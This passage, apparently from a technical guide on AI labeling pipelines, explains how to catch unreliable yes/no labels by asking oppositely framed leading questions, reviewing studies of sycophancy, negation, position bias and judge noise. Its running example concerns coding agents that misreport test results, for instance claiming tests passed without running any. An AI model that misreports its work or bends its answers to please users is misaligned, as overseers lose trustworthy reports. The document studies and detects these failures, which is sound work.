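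A labeler may also ignore a negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on pairs such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" After answering the plain question correctly, the models gave the same answer to the negated one in 37 to 71 percent of cases. The figure was about 52 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. The open models made this mistake more often when they were more confident of the original answer. Few people would ask such questions, and they aren't yes/no questions. But if labelers make the same mistake, writing a pair with "not" could cause the filter to discard labels on items the labeler knows well.

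An opposite word is the better choice if the instructions define it as the exact negation of the first word. If no such word exists, "it is true that" and "it is false that" are a reasonable substitute. Either way, the engineer should first try both versions on a few dozen items with known answers, without any hint. Without a hint, any contradictions come from the wording or from chance.

### Questions, statements and commands

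The next choice is how to hint at an answer. *Ask don't tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) compared plain questions with statements of increasing certainty. The team, at the UK AI Security Institute, used GPT-5 to draft 40 yes/no questions on debatable points about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. Each question also had ten versions that asserted the claim or its negation as a bare statement, a belief or a conviction. The beliefs and convictions were attributed to either "I" or "the user".

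GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to each version ten times in 150 to 200 words. Two grader models scored the responses from 0 to 15 on five signs of sycophancy, such as flattery and avoiding disagreement. Responses to plain questions scored close to zero, and responses to the other messages scored 24 percentage points higher on the grading scale. In the team's statistical model, where higher estimates mean more sycophancy, bare statements were at −0.14, beliefs at 0.72 and convictions at 0.82. Most of the increase came from adding "I believe" or "the user believes", while sounding convinced added little. First-person versions scored higher (0.88) than versions about "the user" (0.66).

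The near-zero score for questions is partly a result of the test's design, since a plain question gives the model no opinion to agree with. The topics also had no right answers, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, a summary of the study, leaves prompts with a factually correct answer to future work. The results support using a lead that goes beyond a plain question, but they don't show how many yes/no labels a given lead would change.

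Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, came closer to a labeling task, because their six models had to answer with a single token, such as "A" or "yes". They took 500 items from each of three datasets. In one, people on Reddit asked whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict. Another asked which of two responses to a question was better, and the last consisted of contested debate questions. Just before the answer instruction, the researchers inserted a sentence that nudged the model toward a particular answer or away from it. They wrote 12 matched pairs of nudges for each dataset, using several sentence forms and three levels of certainty. Their score for a pair is

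S = log₁₀ [(P(A | nudge toward A) + τ) / (P(A | nudge away from A) + τ)]

P is the share of items on which the model gives answer A, and τ is one millionth, to prevent division by zero. If a model chooses A on 60 percent of items when nudged toward it and 30 percent when nudged away, S is the base-10 logarithm of 2, or 0.30. A score of 1 means a tenfold difference, and 0 means no effect. A negative score means the model tends to answer against the nudge.

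The next table gives the scores for the most certain nudges in the task of choosing between two responses.

| Model | "It's certainly A." | "Certainly it's A, isn't it?" | "Consider that it's certainly A." | "Isn't it certainly A?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.73 | 0.10 | 1.83 | 0.02 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 2.30 | 0.59 | 5.97 | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.50 | 0.10 | 1.98 | 0.13 |
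| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.17 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.52 | 0.34 | 1.60 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.98 |

Plain statements and commands had a much larger effect than questions on every model but Gemma. Llama was 67 times as likely to choose A when the command pointed to A as when it pointed away, while the question made almost no difference. Bhalla and Gligorić conclude that commands are the strongest and most consistent trigger, and that their effect grows in every model as the wording becomes more certain. Their full results include exceptions, such as Gemma's score on this task, which fell from 0.73 to 0.42 when "probably" became "certainly".

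τ produces most of the apparent millionfold effect in Mistral's score of 5.97. The score implies that Mistral chose A on about 93 percent of items when nudged toward A and on none when nudged away. If it had chosen A on just one of the 500 items when nudged away, the score would have been 2.67. The ratio also doesn't show how many answers changed. A drop from 60 to 30 percent scores the same as a drop from 6 to 3 percent, although a filter would lose ten times as many labels in the first case.

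More forceful wording doesn't always draw more agreement. On the debate questions, "Isn't it certainly the case?" gave Claude Haiku a score of −0.97, meaning the model was about nine times as likely to answer yes when the nudge pointed to no as when it pointed to yes. A labeler that answers against the nudge like this will produce double rejections. With tag questions, *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* found that "maybe?" drew more agreement than a confident tag in 103 of 106 models.

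The position of the hint matters too. Kim and colleagues gave nine open models multiple-choice questions about law, finance and medicine. Accuracy was between 67 and 85 percent, depending on the model, when the question was neutral but came with facts that favored a wrong option. It was between 28 and 61 percent when the question itself named the wrong option. This suggests putting the hint in the question rather than in a remark beside it.

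Nobody seems to have tested how strongly the questions should lead the labeler for a filter to work best. Stronger wording exposes more labels that depend on the wording, but it also discards judgments that would have stayed the same under any question the pipeline was likely to ask. A sensible start is to compare a tag question such as "right?" with a firm statement on items with known answers. Commands are riskier despite their large effect, because a labeler that agrees with "Consider that it's certainly A" may just be following instructions, which is usually what the engineer wants.

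### Telling the labeler to resist

Adding "do not be sycophantic" to both prompts may not improve the labels. When Bhalla and Gligorić tried this on the debate questions, the instruction reduced the effect of the nudges in some models, but it made Llama more sycophantic and pushed Claude Haiku further toward disagreeing. It helped least when the nudge sounded most certain.

Making the models consider the opposite premise worked better. The researchers gave them ten worked examples, each with five steps: identify what the user's remark suggests, ask what the answer would be if the remark had suggested the opposite, judge from general knowledge, answer while ignoring the remark, and then decide. The final answer agreed with the user's remark in five examples and disagreed in the other five, so a model couldn't succeed by learning to always disagree. Llama's scores fell to 0.07 and 0.06 for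 the two higher levels of certainty. Gemma still scored 0.37 at the highest level, and Claude Haiku overcorrected to −0.37. The same examples also helped most models on the other two datasets.

This method is an alternative to the opposite-framing check because it may remove much of the framing effect in one longer call. But the debate questions have no correct answers, so the experiment shows only that the answers depended less on the framing, not that they became more accurate. Another alternative is to have the model rewrite a statement as a question before responding, which Dubois and colleagues found reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. In a labeling pipeline, the engineer can write a neutral question from the start.

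### Why the lead must not contain evidence

A labeler that changes its answer after learning something relevant is behaving rationally. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) use a medical example to distinguish evidence from pressure. Someone who explains how a drug moves through the body is offering evidence, while someone who says "As a doctor, you should agree with me" is applying pressure. By their definition, a model that isn't sycophantic must both keep the same answer regardless of pressure and change it when the evidence points the other way.

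If one version of a question mentions that the log ends without errors and the other mentions a warning, the labeler has a good reason to answer them differently. The engineer then can't tell whether the labeler is being sycophantic or responding sensibly to new information. This problem remains even if the log contains both facts, because mentioning one suggests that it matters more. "I checked the log" causes the same problem, because it is testimony from someone who claims to have looked.

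Even a bare hint can count as weak evidence. Suppose a labeler treats the asker's hints as right 70 percent of the time. If it has 99 percent confidence in a label and the hint points the other way, Bayes' rule lowers its confidence to about 98 percent, so its answer shouldn't change. If it started at only 55 percent, its confidence drops to 34 percent and it should switch. A labeler can therefore reasonably contradict itself on some borderline items without being sycophantic. The template gives the same hint for every item, so the hint provides no evidence about the label, but the labeler doesn't have that information.

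### Matching the two versions

The two questions should be as similar as possible apart from direction, because harmless-looking changes can have large effects. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compared several phrasings of one annotation prompt. Rearranging the clauses shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to the other phrasings. Replacing words with synonyms shifted them by about 3 points, which was not statistically significant. An engineer who reverses the premise and also restructures the sentence could easily mistake the effect of the restructuring for the effect of the reversal.

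Some disagreement will remain even if the two questions are well matched. *BiAxisBias* (2026) asked models whether they agreed with various statements, using five equivalent wordings without opposite hints. Two wordings gave different yes/no answers 7.0 percent of the time on average, compared with 4.2 percent for the same prompt run twice. Those rates won't carry over to other labelers and tasks, but they show why the engineer should measure the noise from rewording and from rerunning before attributing every contradiction to the hints.

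Small inconsistencies also add up as the number of questions grows. Kim and colleagues found that their models answered 52 to 61 percent of individual yes/no questions correctly. When they required a model to correctly answer every question about the right option and one wrong option, only 1 to 8 percent of cases passed. That standard involves at least 30 questions, so these results are weak evidence of how often a single pair would pass. But they suggest that requiring agreement across a long list of paraphrases might leave hardly any labels.

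Huang's design is a good model for matching the two questions. Each approve/oppose pair differed only in the verb, and Huang sent every question in a separate call with no memory of the others. Huang also varied whether "yes" or "no" came first, and the order affected the answers. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of 0.70 toward the word "no" and 0.21 toward the option printed last. Both Gemini models favored the option printed first. Reasoning changed the pattern of these biases but did not remove them. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), a study of how models interpret the ordinary meaning of words, also found that reversing the answer order shifted their judgments.

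The answer order should vary across items but stay the same within each pair. Suppose a labeler always picks the first option. If "yes" comes first in both questions, it answers yes twice and the check discards the item. If "yes" comes first in one question and "no" in the other, it answers yes once and no once, and passes the check without having considered the reply. If the budget allows four calls per item, the engineer can run the pair in both orders and keep the label only if all four answers support it.

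### Three drafts for the coding assistant

The next table shows how a pair for the coding assistant might develop.

| Draft | Hint toward "accurate" | Hint toward "misreported" |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | "This is a good reply, right?" | "This reply is dishonest, right?" |
| Bad | "The log ends without errors, so this reply reports its test results accurately, right?" | "I'm certain it is not the case that the agent ran the tests and the reply reports the results accurately." |
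| Good | "This reply reports its test results accurately, right?" | "This reply reports its test results inaccurately, right?" |

The questions in the first draft are about two different things, whether a reply is good and whether it is dishonest. A clumsy but truthful reply is neither, so a careful labeler answers no to both. A labeler might reasonably answer yes to both if a reply fixes a difficult bug and then lies about one test. Neither question is limited to test results, and calling a reply "dishonest" also requires a judgment about intent, which the labeler may be unable to make from a log.

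The second draft keeps to the topic, but only one version contains evidence and only the other expresses certainty. The "not" is also ambiguous. The sentence could mean either that the agent did not both run the tests and report them accurately, or that the agent skipped the tests and the reply accurately says so. A labeler could answer the two questions differently for any of these reasons.

The two questions in the good pair differ by only one word. "Inaccurately" replaces "misreports" from the earlier version, so the sentences match more closely and don't suggest deceit. Both prompts end with the same instructions. A test result is any statement in the reply about whether tests ran or passed. The report is inaccurate if any of those statements lacks support in the log, and accurate otherwise. The labeler can answer "yes", "no" or "no test results". If an agent claims that tests passed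 without having run any, its report therefore counts as inaccurate under both questions, and the labeler doesn't have to decide what the engineer meant.

### Choosing between two answers

Many AI labels are preferences between two responses, like the comparisons in Constitutional AI. For these labels, the opposite questions are "The first response is better, right?" and "The second response is better, right?" Both claims can be false, because the responses can be equally good, so both questions need "about equal" as a third answer. The instructions should also define "better", whether as less harmful, more accurate or more useful.

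Bhalla and Gligorić wrote their second nudge as "It's certainly not A". Naming the other response is safer for a filter, because a labeler that overlooks "not" would read both nudges as hints toward A. Preferences are also likely to be fragile. All six of their models had higher average scores when choosing between responses than when judging the personal conflicts. Claude Haiku averaged 0.74 on the choices and 0.14 on the conflicts, but the difference was tiny for Llama.

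Asking two opposite questions doesn't detect a labeler that favors whichever response comes first. Such a labeler answers yes to "The first response is better, right?" and no to "The second response is better, right?", so its answers are consistent. To detect this bias, the engineer has to swap the responses and ask both questions again. If the labeler then picks the other text, its label depended on position and should be discarded. This takes four calls per comparison. An engineer limited to two calls can at least randomize which response comes first for each item.

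## Scoring the two answers

The engineer translates each answer into a verdict on the item, keeps the label if the two verdicts match, and leaves the item unlabeled if they don't. It is harder to judge how reliable a matching label is, because the labeler may have been right twice, made the same mistake twice, or matched by luck.

### What a match proves

A labeler should accept exactly one of two contradictory premises. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this requirement negation consistency and gives the example of Llama 2 70B, which violated it by answering "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?" Difficulty with the word "not" may partly explain this double acceptance.

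A labeler that answers both questions correctly must give matching verdicts, so a mismatch proves that it made a mistake. When the two premises are contradictories, a labeler that accepts both or rejects both has made exactly one mistake. Matching verdicts don't prove that the labels are correct, because both can be wrong. Cheng and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that logically consistent models can be "directly verified for correctness" without complicated benchmarks.

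People can also be consistent without being right. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked five annotators to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. The annotators' labels never contradicted each other, but only 60 percent of their test-set labels were correct, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

### Stance and pull

Huang gives two formulas that separate a labeler's view of an item from the effect of the question. Let p₁ be the probability that the labeler's answer to "This reply reports its test results accurately, right?" amounts to the verdict "accurate", which here means yes. Let p₂ be the probability that its answer to the opposite question amounts to the same verdict, which there means no. Then

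z = p₁ + p₂ − 1

b = p₁ − p₂

The stance, z, ranges from −1, when the labeler is certain to judge the report inaccurate, to 1, when the labeler is certain to judge it accurate. The pull, b, is positive if the labeler tends to say yes regardless of the premise and negative if it tends to say no. A tendency to say yes raises p₁ and lowers p₂, so it largely cancels in the sum and appears in the difference.

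| Labeler's behavior on one item | p₁ | p₂ | z | b | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled on "accurate" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0 | 90.5% |
| Leans to "accurate", says yes easily | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 34% |
| Always says yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The last column assumes that the two answers come from separate conversations and are independent. The chance of a match is then p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which simplifies to (1 + z² − b²)/2. A match is more likely when the stance is strong and less likely when the pull is strong, in either direction. The chance of double acceptance minus the chance of double rejection equals b, so b corresponds to the gap in the crime survey.

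Both probabilities have to refer to the same verdict, such as "accurate", rather than to the answer "yes". The labeler in the first row says yes to "accurately" 95 percent of the time and to "inaccurately" 5 percent of the time, so it judges the work accurate 95 percent of the time under either wording. An engineer who subtracts one rate of yes answers from the other gets 0.9 and may report a large bias, even though the wording had no effect.

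Huang found that the pull is strongest where the model is nearly undecided and vanishes where it has a clear view. The paper fits this pattern with

p₁ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₂ = σ((θ − m)/s)

where θ is the model's underlying view on a scale from −1 to 1, m is the push from the wording, and s is how gradually the answers change around the tipping point. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If m and s are both 0.2, an item at the tipping point (θ = 0) has p₁ = 0.73 and p₂ = 0.27, so b is 0.46. For a clear-cut item (θ = 1), both probabilities are above 0.98 and b is only 0.02. The push is the same in both cases, so a labeler tested only on easy items can look immune to framing.

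A measured pull near zero may also result from two pulls that offset each other. GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost no pull on ordinary yes/no questions, but when it had to answer with A or B, it favored whichever letter stood for yes. This preference shrank when Huang reworded the whole question instead of swapping one verb, so it may not appear with other question pairs. The finding is still a reason to measure the pull with the answer format the pipeline will use.

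### One answer per question is a noisy reading

With one call per question, the engineer sees only a single draw from each of p₁ and p₂, so the estimate of b must be −1, 0 or 1. In the table, 9.5 percent of items fail for the labeler with no pull (first row), and 34 percent still pass for the labeler with a strong pull (second row).

How much this matters depends on how often labelers change their answers by chance. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini which of two responses was better, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict on the same question. The rate varied widely between questions. Each model gave the same verdict all 50 times on roughly three questions in ten, and differed from its majority more than 20 percent of the time on about as many. On average, a majority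 vote needed 11 trials to have a 95 percent chance of matching the 50-trial verdict. These figures are probably high for labeling in general, because Yagubyan deliberately chose responses of similar quality and shuffled their order between trials, so a preference for one position may account for some of the changes.

Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose its most probable next token, helps but doesn't make the answers fully repeatable. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times per item at that setting, with the model version fixed. On a benchmark of 500 user prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts flipped 4.9 percent of the time overall and about 40 percent of the time on items where its verdict changed at least once. The rate was 0.13 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and between 5 and 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ayyagari suspects causes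 in the cloud service, such as rounding differences that depend on which other requests the hardware is processing, but did not test them.

The noise was smaller in a task close to the running example. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 reports by agents that had not covered all their files. It decided whether each agent had admitted this, left it out or claimed otherwise. The judge gave the same verdict in all eight repetitions for 91.1 percent of the reports, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7 percent of the time.

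Chance changes also tend to affect the items a labeler is least sure about. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) includes a test of Jev, a model that returns the probability that an answer meets a grading criterion. Over five passes, verdicts changed only on items with an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. So noise will rarely cause the filter to discard a label the labeler was sure of, but it will let some uncertain labels through.

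An engineer who can see the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" can read p₁ and p₂ directly. This works less well if the labeler reasons before answering, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model assigns those probabilities. The alternative is to repeat the calls. For the labeler in the second row, one call per question estimates b with a standard error of 0.55, and ten calls per question reduce it to 0.17. Repeating calls this many times is too expensive for a whole dataset but affordable for a sample.

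Repeating a question can't replace asking the opposite one, because a labeler can give the same answer every time when the wording leads it to that answer. In Huang's study, when models rated the same course of action several times in identical words, 40 percent of the repeated questions got the same rating every time. When the wording varied, about nine-tenths of the variation in a typical model's ratings came from the wording and a tenth from chance.

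### A worked example with 1,000 items

In this example with invented numbers, a labeler judges 1,000 coding replies, 500 with accurate test reports and 500 with inaccurate ones. It reliably gives the correct label under both framings for 600 replies. On another 100 it makes a firm error, giving the same wrong label under both framings. Its answers on the remaining 300 are unstable. It accepts both premises 150 times, rejects both 60 times and gives consistent answers by chance 90 times. Half the replies in each of these groups have accurate test reports.

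| Labeler's state | Replies | Right with one framing | Kept by the filter | Right among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Firmly wrong | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Accepts both premises | 150 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects both premises | 60 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Consistent by chance | 90 | 45 | 90 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 750 | 790 | 645 |

A single framing therefore has an expected accuracy of 75 percent. The filter keeps 790 labels, of which 645, or 81.6 percent, are right. It removes 105 wrong labels and 105 right ones, so the discarded labels are no more accurate than chance.

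Most of the errors the filter removes are also of one kind, inaccurate replies marked as accurate. Under "accurately, right?", the labeler marks all 150 replies in the double-acceptance group as accurate, which is wrong for 75 of them. Its double rejections add only 30 errors, where it marks accurate replies as inaccurate. Of the 145 errors that remain after filtering, 100 are firm errors and 45 are lucky passes.

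The reject-both rule would keep only the 60 double rejections. In each, the first answer implies "inaccurate" and the second implies "accurate", so the rule would keep 60 items with no usable label and discard all 645 correct ones.

The filter looks less effective when compared with a check that uses two neutral wordings. Suppose that without a leading premise, the labeler guesses with even odds each time on the 300 unstable items. Its two answers then match on 150 of them, 75 correctly, and the neutral check keeps 850 labels with an accuracy of 79.4 percent. Leading premises raise accuracy by about two points but discard 60 more labels. All of that gain comes from making unstable items fail the check 70 percent of the time instead of 50. If the premises had no effect on those items, both checks would perform equally well.

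The gain also depends on how many of the labeler's mistakes are firm. In each row of the next table, accuracy under one framing is 75 percent, 30 percent of the unstable items pass, and half of those that pass have the right label.

| Known | Firmly wrong | No stable view | Labels kept | Accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 500 | 650 | 88.5% |
| 600 | 100 | 300 | 790 | 81.6% |
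| 700 | 200 | 100 | 930 | 76.9% |
| 750 | 250 | 0 | 1,000 | 75.0% |

The gain is more than 13 points when the labeler has no firm errors and zero when all its errors are firm. The pass rate rises as the gain falls, so an engineer who sees every item pass can't tell whether the labeler is excellent or is making firm errors.

Filtering can even lower accuracy where firm errors outnumber correct judgments. Suppose 100 of the replies come with logs that end in a misleading summary line. The labeler is firmly right on 20 of them, firmly wrong on 60, and has no stable answer for the other 20. Six of those last 20 pass the filter, and three of the six are right. With one framing, 30 percent of the labels are correct. After filtering, 23 of the remaining 86 are correct, or 26.7 percent. An improvement in the dataset as a whole could easily hide this drop.

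### Why firm errors survive

When the labeler is firmly wrong about an accurate report, it says no to "accurately, right?" and yes to "inaccurately, right?" It gives the same answers when it correctly identifies an inaccurate report, so any rule that uses only the answers must treat the two items alike. More paraphrases or repetitions can catch lucky passes, but even a rule that caught all 90 of them would leave 600 correct labels out of 700, so no consistency check in the example can exceed 85.7 percent accuracy.

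Some firm errors come from sycophancy toward the reply being labeled, which the check can miss because it was designed to catch sycophancy toward the question. The two questions reverse the hint about the label but leave the item unchanged. If the coding assistant confidently announces that all tests passed and the labeler takes its word for it, the labeler will answer under both framings that the report is accurate.

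*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied similar errors in open models answering trivia and science questions. It called an error self-consistent if 15 randomly sampled answers all meant the same as the model's default wrong answer. As Qwen and Llama models grew from a few billion parameters to about 70 billion, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If newer labelers follow the same trend, a growing share of their mistakes will pass the filter. But Tan and colleagues repeated each question in the same words, so some of the self-consistent errors might have changed under a leading premise.

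The researchers also tested a detector that measures how much a model's samples disagree. They scored it by how often it ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. The detector scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores on self-consistent errors are almost true by definition, because the researchers had selected those errors for their lack of disagreement.

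Evidence from outside the labeler can help catch its self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues used this difference to build a detector that reads the internal activity of a second model as well as the first. The detector needs examples with known answers for training, and it improved detection of self-consistent errors in all four models they tested.

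### Contrast-consistent search

Researchers have already tried to use consistency to find truth without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for a model's knowledge in its internal activity instead of its answers. For each yes/no question, the method builds one text that answers "Yes" and another that answers "No". It records the model's activity on both and removes the average difference between the two groups, so that the words "Yes" and "No" themselves don't give the answer away. It then trains a small probe to turn each recording into a probability that the text is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimizes the average of

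[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to one. The second prevents the probe from satisfying the first by answering 0.5 to everything. If p₁ = p⁺ and p₂ = 1 − p⁻, the first term is b². The final prediction is the average of p₁ and p₂, which equals (1 + z)/2. The probe therefore learns to make the pull small, and its prediction depends only on the stance.

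In tests on ten datasets, the method averaged 71.2 percent accuracy across five models, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers after correcting for their tendency to favor one response. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7 percent. Prompts that began with wrongly answered questions reduced the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4 to 70.9 percent but did not reduce the method's accuracy.

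However, the training objective can't determine which side means "true". A confident probe that gets every question wrong satisfies it as well as one that gets every question right, so Burns and colleagues scored the probe with each side taken as "true" and reported the better result. An AI labeler answers in words, so it doesn't have this problem across a whole dataset. The same ambiguity remains on single items, though, because a labeler that firmly holds a wrong answer can be as consistent across the two framings as one that is right.

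Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can score perfectly on this objective even if its answers have nothing to do with truth. Their proof works for any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, such as whether the question contains an even number of words. If a probe sets p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, its two probabilities add up to one and one of them is always zero, so both terms of the objective are zero. The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that training will find them.

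Farquhar and colleagues found that training often picks up a feature of the prompt other than the review's sentiment. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. Two simpler unsupervised methods then sorted the reviews by the added word, and so did contrast-consistent search in many runs. In a more realistic version, the prompt stated that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched.

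The critique applies only partly to the opposite-framing check. Contrast-consistent search looks through many possible probes for a consistent one, so it can easily find a consistent feature that isn't truth. The check doesn't search this way or train the labeler to be consistent, so agreement between the labeler's answers is somewhat better evidence. But Alice's opinion was the same in both texts of a pair, so reversing the answer did not reveal its influence. The assistant's confident claim is likewise the same under both framings.

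Later work has tried to repair the method or to rely less on consistency. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features by grouping similar recordings and normalizing each group separately, but the most prominent remaining feature may still not be knowledge. Wen and colleagues instead search for a set of labels in which a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others, and add simple rules such as "two different answers can't both be true". Their method reached 90.9 percent accuracy on a test of common misconceptions, compared with 63.0 percent for contrast-consistent search. Removing the rules lowered accuracy on that test only moderately, but the rules were crucial for choosing the better of two responses, where the search otherwise gave almost every item the same label. Wen and colleagues therefore credit most of their success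 to predictability and see consistency mainly as a way to prevent such uniform labels.

Their method has a similar weakness. When the hidden rule was that poems mentioning the sun were better, it did no better than guessing, because the model had no basis for connecting the sun with quality. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested contrast-consistent search and a range of other methods under harder conditions. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy on math problems when the prompt indicated that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were factually correct, most produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Most also gave about as much confidence to their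 labels for political value judgments, which have no correct label, as to their labels for math solutions. No method was reliable in all of these conditions, and combining several helped only partly.

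## Testing the labeler for habits of saying yes or no

The same pair of answers can mean different things from different labelers, because how often a labeler says yes affects how often it passes the opposite-framing check by luck. Suppose a labeler has no view of an item and says yes to 90 percent of leading questions, whichever way they point. It will pass the check, by giving one yes and one no, 18 percent of the time. A labeler that also has no view but says yes to half of such questions will pass 50 percent of the time. The second labeler looks less biased, but the check lets through nearly three times as many of its guesses.

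A labeler that says no to 90 percent of the questions also passes the check only 18 percent of the time. A strong habit in either direction makes guesses easier to catch, but it also makes the check discard labels on items where the labeler leans weakly toward the right answer. The engineer therefore needs to test the labeler for these habits on items with known answers before relying on the check. Published results suggest what to look for, but they vary too much between models, tasks and answer formats to replace the test.

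### How often judges contradict themselves

Hwang and colleagues tested 14 judges on four tasks with correct answers. The judges decided whether an answer was truthful, whether a response gave usable help with a prohibited goal, whether a text was toxic and whether a sentence was grammatical. The prohibited-goal task had 300 examples and the others had 1,000 each. The judges reasoned step by step before answering a positive and a negated question about each example. The table shows the percentage of contradictory answer pairs for seven of the judges. The last column shows each judge's lean toward saying yes, in percentage points.

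| Judge | Truthful | Prohibited goal | Toxic | Grammatical | Average | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4 | 80.1 | 34.2 | 91.6 | 66.3 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 7.9 | +2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7 | 63.0 | 44.9 | 45.4 | 59.5 | −18.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8 | 12.7 | 70.9 | 4.3 | 26.4 | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 10.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 7.6 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.1 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 5.7 | −0.8 |
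| GPT-5 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 5.8 | −1.4 |

Even GPT-5 mini, the most consistent judge, contradicted itself on 5.7 percent of the examples on average. At that rate, 5,700 of 100,000 labels would depend on which question the engineer asked. Two of the small models contradicted themselves more often than the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin. That can happen when a model gives the same answer to nearly every question, because the two questions in a pair always have opposite correct answers.

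Model size explains much, but not all, of the variation. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 4 percent of the grammar examples and 71 percent of the toxicity examples, so an engineer who tested it only on grammar would have been badly misled about its reliability on toxicity. Judges also tended to say yes to the questions about grammar and toxicity but no to those about truthfulness and prohibited goals.

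All four Llama models leaned toward yes and all four OpenAI models toward no, but no lean exceeded 2.5 points. A judge with a small lean can still be unreliable, because saying yes to both framings and saying no to both cancel out in the score. Llama 3.2 1B had almost no lean but contradicted itself on two thirds of the examples. It is therefore better to count the two kinds of contradiction separately. The MMPI needs a second consistency scale for the same reason.

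Hwang and colleagues asked each question once, so some of the contradictions may be chance changes that would also have appeared if they had repeated the same wording. Their rates also measure only consistency, not how many of the consistent pairs were correct.

### Do models prefer the word "no"?

Other studies report a lean toward negative answers. *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2025) observed it in yes/no decisions that require complex reasoning. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (Lu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) found that models judged value statements and the sentiment of texts more negatively when they had to choose between two answers than when they used a continuous scale.

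Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, makes the stronger claim that models answering in English are biased toward the word "no" itself, even when it means agreement. Braun gave five models classification questions about legal texts, 3,394 of them in English. The neutral version offered two options, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions turned the first option into a yes/no question ("Is this clause valid?"), or asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the clause was valid.

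When the neutral choice became a yes/no question, all five models gave answers equivalent to the second option more often, by 31 to 203 percent. This fits a preference for "no". But the neutral version always listed the options in the same order, so the models may have partly favored the first option because it came first, and the change to yes/no may have removed that advantage.

The evidence from the disagreement questions is weaker than it looks. Braun reports that "no" became more common in four of the five models, but this is relative to how often each model chose the second option in the neutral version. Answering no to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means choosing the first option. Compared with first-option choices in the neutral version, "no" was less common than expected in all five models. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, chose the first option 2,915 times in the neutral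 version but answered no to the disagreement question only 1,390 times.

Pairing the "agree" and "disagree" questions removes the need for a neutral baseline. A consistent model answers yes to exactly one question in each pair, for a total of 3,394 yes answers. As in the crime survey, any excess over that total equals the number of pairs with two yes answers minus the number with two no answers.

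| Model | Yes to "Do you agree?" | Yes to "Do you disagree?" | Excess of yes answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | +889 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | +682 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | +952 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | +1,020 |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | −59 |

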